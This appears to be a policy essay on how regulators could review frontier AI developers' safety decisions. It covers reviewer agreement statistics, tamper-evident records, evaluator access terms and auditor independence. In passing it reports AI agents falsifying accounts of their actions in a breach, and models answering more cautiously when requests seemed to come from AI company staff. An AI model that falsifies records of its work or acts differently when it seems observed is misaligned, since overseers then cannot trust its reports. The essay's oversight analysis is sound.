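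The adjusted figure still only estimates what an average reviewer would think. In APSF (2001), an anesthesia safety newsletter, a critic suggested that Hayward and Hofer's reviewers may have wanted to show that errors were rarer than people believed. Adjustment cannot remove such a bias if most reviewers share it. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues also warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities, and would ask reviewers how good the care was rather than whether it could have saved the patient.

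Reviewers also disagreed in England's largest study, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015). Sixty-seven experienced doctors reviewed 3,400 deaths and judged 3.6% avoidable. They had a day's training, a structured form and access to expert advice, but kappa was 0.45 on 486 cases each reviewed by two doctors. The share judged avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13. Care may have improved, but Hogan and colleagues also changed the wording of the question slightly and suspected that doctors had become more reluctant to criticize colleagues.

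### What more reviewers can fix

Averaging several independent reviews reduces the noise. If one review has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviews as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.3, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56.

| Reliability of one review | Average of three | Average of five | Average of ten | Reviews needed for 0.8 |
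|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 23 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 3 |

Each extra reviewer adds less reliability than the one before, so improving the individual reviews can save a lot of work. Raising their reliability from 0.30 to 0.45 halves the number of reviewers needed to reach the same overall reliability. Hogan and colleagues wrote that high reliability would have required five or more reviewers per record, which they could not manage for 3,400 deaths. A hospital can partly avoid the problem by averaging over many deaths to judge its overall care, but a regulator can't do this when deciding whether one developer breached the law in a single case.

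Discussion is a poor substitute for more reviewers. In an American experiment that Klein and colleagues cite, pairs of physicians rated whether care had caused a patient's abnormal laboratory results, discussed their differences and rated the case again. Reliability within pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.71, but reliability between physicians from different pairs rose only from 0.36 to 0.40. Each pair had mostly reached its own consensus, so another pair could still have given a different answer. A unanimous committee verdict is therefore weaker evidence than the same verdict reached by each member separately. Regulators should record each reviewer's vote before the panel meets.

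### Evidence from AI experts

Research on agreement among AI experts mostly concerns model outputs, not developers' decisions. The level of agreement ranges from excellent to very poor.

In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety largely agreed on which of the models' answers were worse, though one expert was consistently stricter than the others. They scored the answers with a detailed rubric. Its harm rating, for example, gave up to 25 points each for how complete an answer was, how easily someone could carry it out, how accessible the necessary resources were and how far it went beyond public information. The reliability of the experts' scores was 0.912 and 0.853 in two comparisons, and the kappas for their verdicts were 0.71 and 0.68.

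*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports low agreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health. The psychiatrists had a detailed rubric and trained together for 90 minutes, but the reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight qualities. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses concerning attention deficit disorder.

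The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a chatbot had been clear enough about its limits. In 96% of the cases where one psychiatrist gave a response 4 out of 5 for this, another gave it 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the other was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not pose as a therapist. Both applied their standards consistently. Averaging more ratings would make the result more stable, but it would reflect a compromise that neither psychiatrist endorsed. Someone with the authority to set the standard has to choose between the two standards.

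How much expert reviewers agree seems to depend on the question. They may agree fairly well about whether a model's instructions for growing a virus are complete, which helps determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. They are likely to disagree more about whether mitigations are adequate, because they must judge how much risk is acceptable as well as how large the risk is.

AI experts also seem to agree more at the extremes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated risks anonymously, saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Among other things, the experts rated how vulnerable groups such as AI users and developers were to each risk. The researchers counted a consensus if 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Experts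 reached consensus on 81% of the pairs of group and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Some of the moderate medians may reflect a split between high and low ratings. The decisions that reach a regulator will often be in this middle range, since people can recognize an obviously reckless release without a panel.

Reviewers of safety frameworks can agree more easily on narrower questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores whether a framework contains certain commitments, not how good those commitments are. It notes that reasonable evaluators might still disagree about whether an ambiguous passage counts. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) addresses quality and suggests having a Delphi panel grade it. If such a panel publishes only a final grade, readers cannot tell whether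 its members agreed.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes replacing the human experts in a Delphi panel with language models, because people's subjective probabilities are hard to reproduce. Ten copies of a model might agree closely, but they would probably miss the same things. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a gain from adding reviewers on the assumption that their errors are independent, so the copies could count for little more than one reviewer. Using models from different developers would help somewhat, but they learn from much of the same text.

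Nobody appears to have published a measure of how often independent reviewers agree about a developer's threshold or safeguard decision. METR's disagreements with Anthropic do not show this, because they are between a reviewer and the developer rather than between two reviewers.

### Whether there are ten experts for each file

If expert reviewers of AI are about as reliable as doctors, a regulator would need roughly ten for each important file. This would take a lot of staff time, but it would not be impossible. At the pace of the six reviewers who examined Google DeepMind's safety case, ten reviewers would need almost seven person-months per file. Covering 20 releases a year would take the equivalent of about 11 full-time reviewers.

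Finding enough people who are both qualified and independent would be harder. A release may require separate groups of specialists in virology, in cyberattacks and in whether models deceive their testers. Many of these specialists work for developers or advise them. For instance, the 14 outside experts whom OpenAI surveyed about the pass marks for Astra's new biology tests could not independently review those marks.

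To save experts' time, a regulator could have three reviewers judge each file separately and add more only if they disagreed or if their finding would lead to a serious penalty. It could also divide a large question into smaller ones. For example, three virologists might agree on whether a test measures useful laboratory skill, and a larger panel could then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

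### Protecting reviewers and those they review

Doctors may hesitate to criticize a colleague who could sue them. The US Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 therefore protects participants in peer review from most claims for damages if the review meets four conditions. The reviewers must reasonably believe that they are improving care, make a reasonable effort to establish the facts, give the doctor fair notice and a hearing, and reasonably believe that the facts justify their action. These conditions concern how the reviewers reached their verdict, so a review can meet them even if the verdict was wrong. Courts presume that a review meets the conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise.

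State laws usually keep a hospital's review files confidential. This encourages reviewers to be frank, but it can also hide unfair reviews. An AI regulator could withhold trade secrets and reviewers' names while publishing how the panel voted, so outsiders could see how much its members disagreed.

Competitors can abuse peer review, as the surgeon Timothy Patrick's case shows. Patrick declined a partnership at a clinic in Astoria, Oregon, and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic dominated the staff of the town's only hospital. In 1981, one of them asked the hospital to review Patrick's right to treat patients there, and another chaired the committee that heard the charges. Patrick resigned before the committee could rule, and he sued. A jury awarded him $650,000 for antitrust violations, and the trial court tripled the award.

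The clinic's doctors argued that they were immune because Oregon required hospitals to conduct peer review. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the US Supreme Court disagreed because no state official actively supervised the reviewers' decisions. Under the 1986 Act, which Congress passed while the case was under way, a hearing can qualify if the panel members do not compete economically with the doctor under review.

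The danger is at least as great in frontier AI, where a few companies employ many of the best-qualified reviewers. A rival could exaggerate a flaw to delay a competitor's release, or overlook one in the hope of similar treatment later. Regulators should let rivals submit evidence but not vote, and someone outside the panel should be able to overturn its findings.

### Where medicine is a poor guide

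Hospitals produce thousands of similar cases, and doctors share standards for many of them. *Profiling Quality of Care* (Hofer, Asch and colleagues, 2004) found that reviewers agreed more about conditions for which research had established good practice, such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A single review had a reliability of 0.46 for these conditions, compared with 0.16 to 0.26 for others. Frontier AI has few settled standards for safeguards, so it looks more like the conditions without established good practice, where at least 12 reviewers would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.8.

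But AI reviewers have an advantage over doctors reviewing a death, who cannot treat the patient again. An AI reviewer with access to the model can rerun a disputed test, which could settle disagreements about what the model can do.

A regulator could measure agreement directly by collecting files on 60 decisions from several developers, covering capability thresholds, safeguards and responses to alerts. It would recruit 30 reviewers from audit firms, government and universities and randomly assign each reviewer ten files, so that five people reviewed every file. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* describes a planned study of English hospitals that uses random assignment in a similar way. It has 80 reviewers and 4,000 records, and a fifth of the records get two reviewers each.

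The AI reviewers would not know the outcomes, and they would record separate verdicts on whether the developer followed its framework, reasoned carefully and reached an acceptable answer. Some would judge the same file again months later, to show how much of the disagreement arises because individual reviewers are inconsistent. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues could not separate this inconsistency from other noise, because none of their reviewers rated a case twice. Afterwards, the regulator would interview reviewers who disagreed to find out whether one had missed a fact or they were applying different standards.

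With 300 reviews, the regulator could estimate a reliability near 0.3 to within about 0.12, which is precise enough to tell whether a panel needs about ten members or only three. The regulator should calculate reliability separately for each question, since reviewers might agree closely on whether a developer followed its framework but disagree on whether its safeguards were adequate.

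## Can the reviewer trust the records and act independently?

Every form of review except strict liability depends on records that accurately show how the developer made its decision, and on a reviewer who is free to call that decision poor. If the records are false, several reviewers may read them, agree with each other and still be wrong. Under strict liability, a court can make a developer pay for harm without knowing how the developer made its decision.

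### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

A developer should record its forecasts, its staff's objections and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. It should also keep complete logs of its tests, so that a reviewer can find any that it ran but left out of its report. These records help only if nobody can rewrite them once the outcome is known.

Developers can use a cryptographic hash to prove that a record has not changed since the day of the decision. A typed date proves little, since anyone can change it. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. On the day of the decision, the developer sends the string to the regulator and keeps the file. A year later, the developer hands over the file and the regulator recalculates the string. If the two strings match, the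 file has not changed. The developer should add random characters to very short entries, because an outsider could otherwise uncover a forecast such as "5%" by calculating the string for every percentage from 0 to 100.

A dishonest company could still send in three strings, for forecasts of 2%, 10% and 40%, and later produce only the file that best fits the outcome. The regulator should therefore make developers number their entries and produce all of them. If each entry also contains the previous entry's string, nobody can remove or replace one without breaking the sequence.

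Reviewers can also compare the records with others that the decision-makers do not control, such as backups and bills for computing time. If a log lists 40 test runs and the computing records show 55, the developer has to explain the other 15. If a developer altered 50 of 1,000 entries, a reviewer who checks a random 60 against backups has about a 96% chance of finding at least one alteration. If the developer altered only the one entry that mattered, the chance falls to 6%. Reviewers should therefore check every record of the most important decisions and sample the rest.

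American financial auditors follow a simpler rule, which bars them from deleting anything from an audit file after the period for completing it has ended. They may add material, but they must record who added it, when and why. Some have broken this rule. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after the SEC found that the firm had altered past audit work. Its staff had obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine.

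Reviewers cannot recover records that were never made, such as the missing filter logs on Anthropic's contractor platforms. AI agents can also falsify their accounts of what they did, as some did in the Hugging Face breach. As agents take over more of a developer's testing, the logs should come from software that the agents cannot edit.

### What companies let reviewers see and publish

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only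 minor edits in response. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

The terms still favored the companies. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked METR's findings. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its choices. Each omission may have been reasonable, but if nearly all favor the companies, the report as a whole will make the companies look better than they are.

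METR had deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and did about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

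Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why a reviewer needs the private version. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

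Anthropic apparently published that report without an outside review, although Zvi notes that it included a review by the company's own model, Claude. Three months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

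In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's visit lasts six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months.

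*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

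The condition on employees' statements could seriously weaken a process review. If an engineer reports that a manager dismissed a warning in conversation, there may be no document to prove it, and OpenAI would decide whether the public hears the details.

| | METR's pilot with four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | February to March 2026 | August to October 2026 | Four months, announced in November 2026 |
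| What the company can withhold | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information | Confidential information, and employees' statements that nobody else can confirm |
| What the reviewer can tell readers about the gaps | METR noted the redactions it considered highly relevant | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refusals to confirm statements limit the conclusions |

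### How much an audit takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how far the auditor relied on the company's word. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 was the best practice in early 2026, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI generally.

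Level 2 is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at Level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Until then, a reviewer's approval means only that, if the records are genuine, the developer's process was careful.

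Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to the model's internals, its training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarize it for them. A summary protects secrets, but the auditor then has to trust the system that wrote it. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. If an auditor approved a model's safeguards and the developer then replaced a filter, the approval would lapse.

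Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Scientific American that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. He argued that auditors mainly need access to people. An interview can show which documents mattered and whether the manager who signed a safety case understood it.

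### Internal auditors and whistleblowers

Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so they do not depend on the managers whose decisions they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) argues that internal auditors can examine more than most outsiders, and do so more often. They could test the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way the company makes decisions. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Findings about who can stop a release last longer and cost less to produce.

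Developers make major releases about every 110 days, so an internal team that audits annually would see three releases between audits. A team that checks continuously could confirm each week that staff had recorded their forecasts before running a test.

An entirely in-house audit team protects confidential information better than an outside firm but is less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an in-house chief audit executive bring in outside specialists. They analyze these options without testing them, and they cite a warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Internal audit is therefore a poor substitute for an outside judgment, though it is a good way to keep records honest.

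Whistleblowers can point a reviewer to records that the company did not mention. An auditor cannot ask for a message without knowing that it exists, but an employee can name the meeting where someone raised a concern. The auditor can then check the employee's account against dated records. Illinois will require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Its protection against retaliation covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a missing log might not qualify.

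### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Illinois limits who may carry out the audits it requires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the rules. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

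Illinois auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to spot a contradiction between documents read a month apart. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but this requirement doesn't cover the messages and drafts the auditor relied on.

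An auditor may still fear losing the client. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for four more years. If an unfavorable report raises the chance of losing all that income from 10% to 40%, the report costs the firm an expected $6 million, even though no payment depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and make staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. They would also standardize contracts so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and they want alternatives to having the audited company pay. Of these measures, Latham & Watkins mention only disclosure in Illinois.

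The White House accord is vaguer. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune commentary, Desai (2026) objects that it does not define who qualifies as an outside auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on auditors' work. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from such requirements, but the objection holds unless the standards due in January settle these points.

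Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want customers to trust the technology.

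A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but the team that does the work could depend on one.

Reviewers who take no fees can still depend on companies in other ways. METR is funded by donations, but it relies on companies for access to their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks these ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for accountants, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

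METR has published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike, including the one about the early-warning threshold. This suggests METR can be frank when a risk is low, but it is weaker evidence of what METR would do if a finding could stop a major release and end METR's access.

Some critics object to placing evaluators inside companies at all. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026, Just Security) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, Scientific American) quotes Chiodo's worry that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticize people who have become almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the setup a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo also objects that Anthropic kept the right to redact. Its chief executive, Dario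 Amodei, says the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable, but Edwards still expects redactions to depend on politics and commerce.

The case for embedding evaluators is that they otherwise arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the argument, but the dates of the breach support it.

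Regulators could keep most of the benefit by having embedded evaluators collect the evidence and reviewers who had never worked at the company reach the verdict. Evaluators should also avoid identifying themselves to the model as the developer's employees. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce gave models identical tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the requests seemed to come from an AI company's staff, although the effects were small on average.

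Commercial ties can also develop after a review starts. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules should cover takeover talks as well as jobs, because a firm that hopes to be bought could lose the sale as well as its fee if it writes a harsh report.

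### Inspecting the auditors

Accounting faced this problem after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. Andersen earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it, and its staff destroyed documents as regulators began to investigate. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, who had previously reviewed one another.

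The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors select audits, read the files and ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They found that auditors had too little evidence in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and an auditor with too little evidence may still approve accurate accounts, much as METR agreed with a conclusion that Anthropic had supported poorly. These rates therefore do not mean that 39% of companies published false accounts. A rate may also fall because inspectors picked easier audits.

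Researchers have found better evidence that inspection helps. Some countries did not let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux compared those whose auditors could be inspected with those whose auditors could not. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, which suggests investors trusted the figures more. Neither study was a randomized experiment, and both concern a profession with detailed standards.

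Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The nonprofit would need the legal power to see the auditor's file and the developer's unredacted evidence. Otherwise, a developer could hide the same facts from the nonprofit that it had kept from the public.

The inspectors would also need standards to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of auditing is less developed than discussion of it suggests, because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an outsider can verify or refute. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, wants the evidence itself to be more public. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication cannot be enough, since some details must stay secret and others take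 expertise to interpret. Both approaches could start with developers publishing precise claims and auditors checking them against the confidential evidence.

A levy that developers could not withhold would keep the inspectors independent of any one company. The PCAOB is funded mostly by fees on listed companies and brokers, and Illinois already plans to charge large AI developers for the cost of administering its law. Inspectors would also have to wait before joining a company they had inspected. In the KPMG case, the secret lists came from current and former PCAOB employees.

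Finding those staff may be the hardest part. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that few outside organizations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. An inspectorate would compete with auditors and developers for the same experts.

Because there are few developers, inspectors could examine every audit instead of a sample. But if five companies each had one audit a year, one deficient audit would move the deficiency rate by 20 percentage points, so the rate would show little about whether auditing was improving. Inspectors would learn more by having a second team repeat part of each audit without seeing the first team's conclusions.
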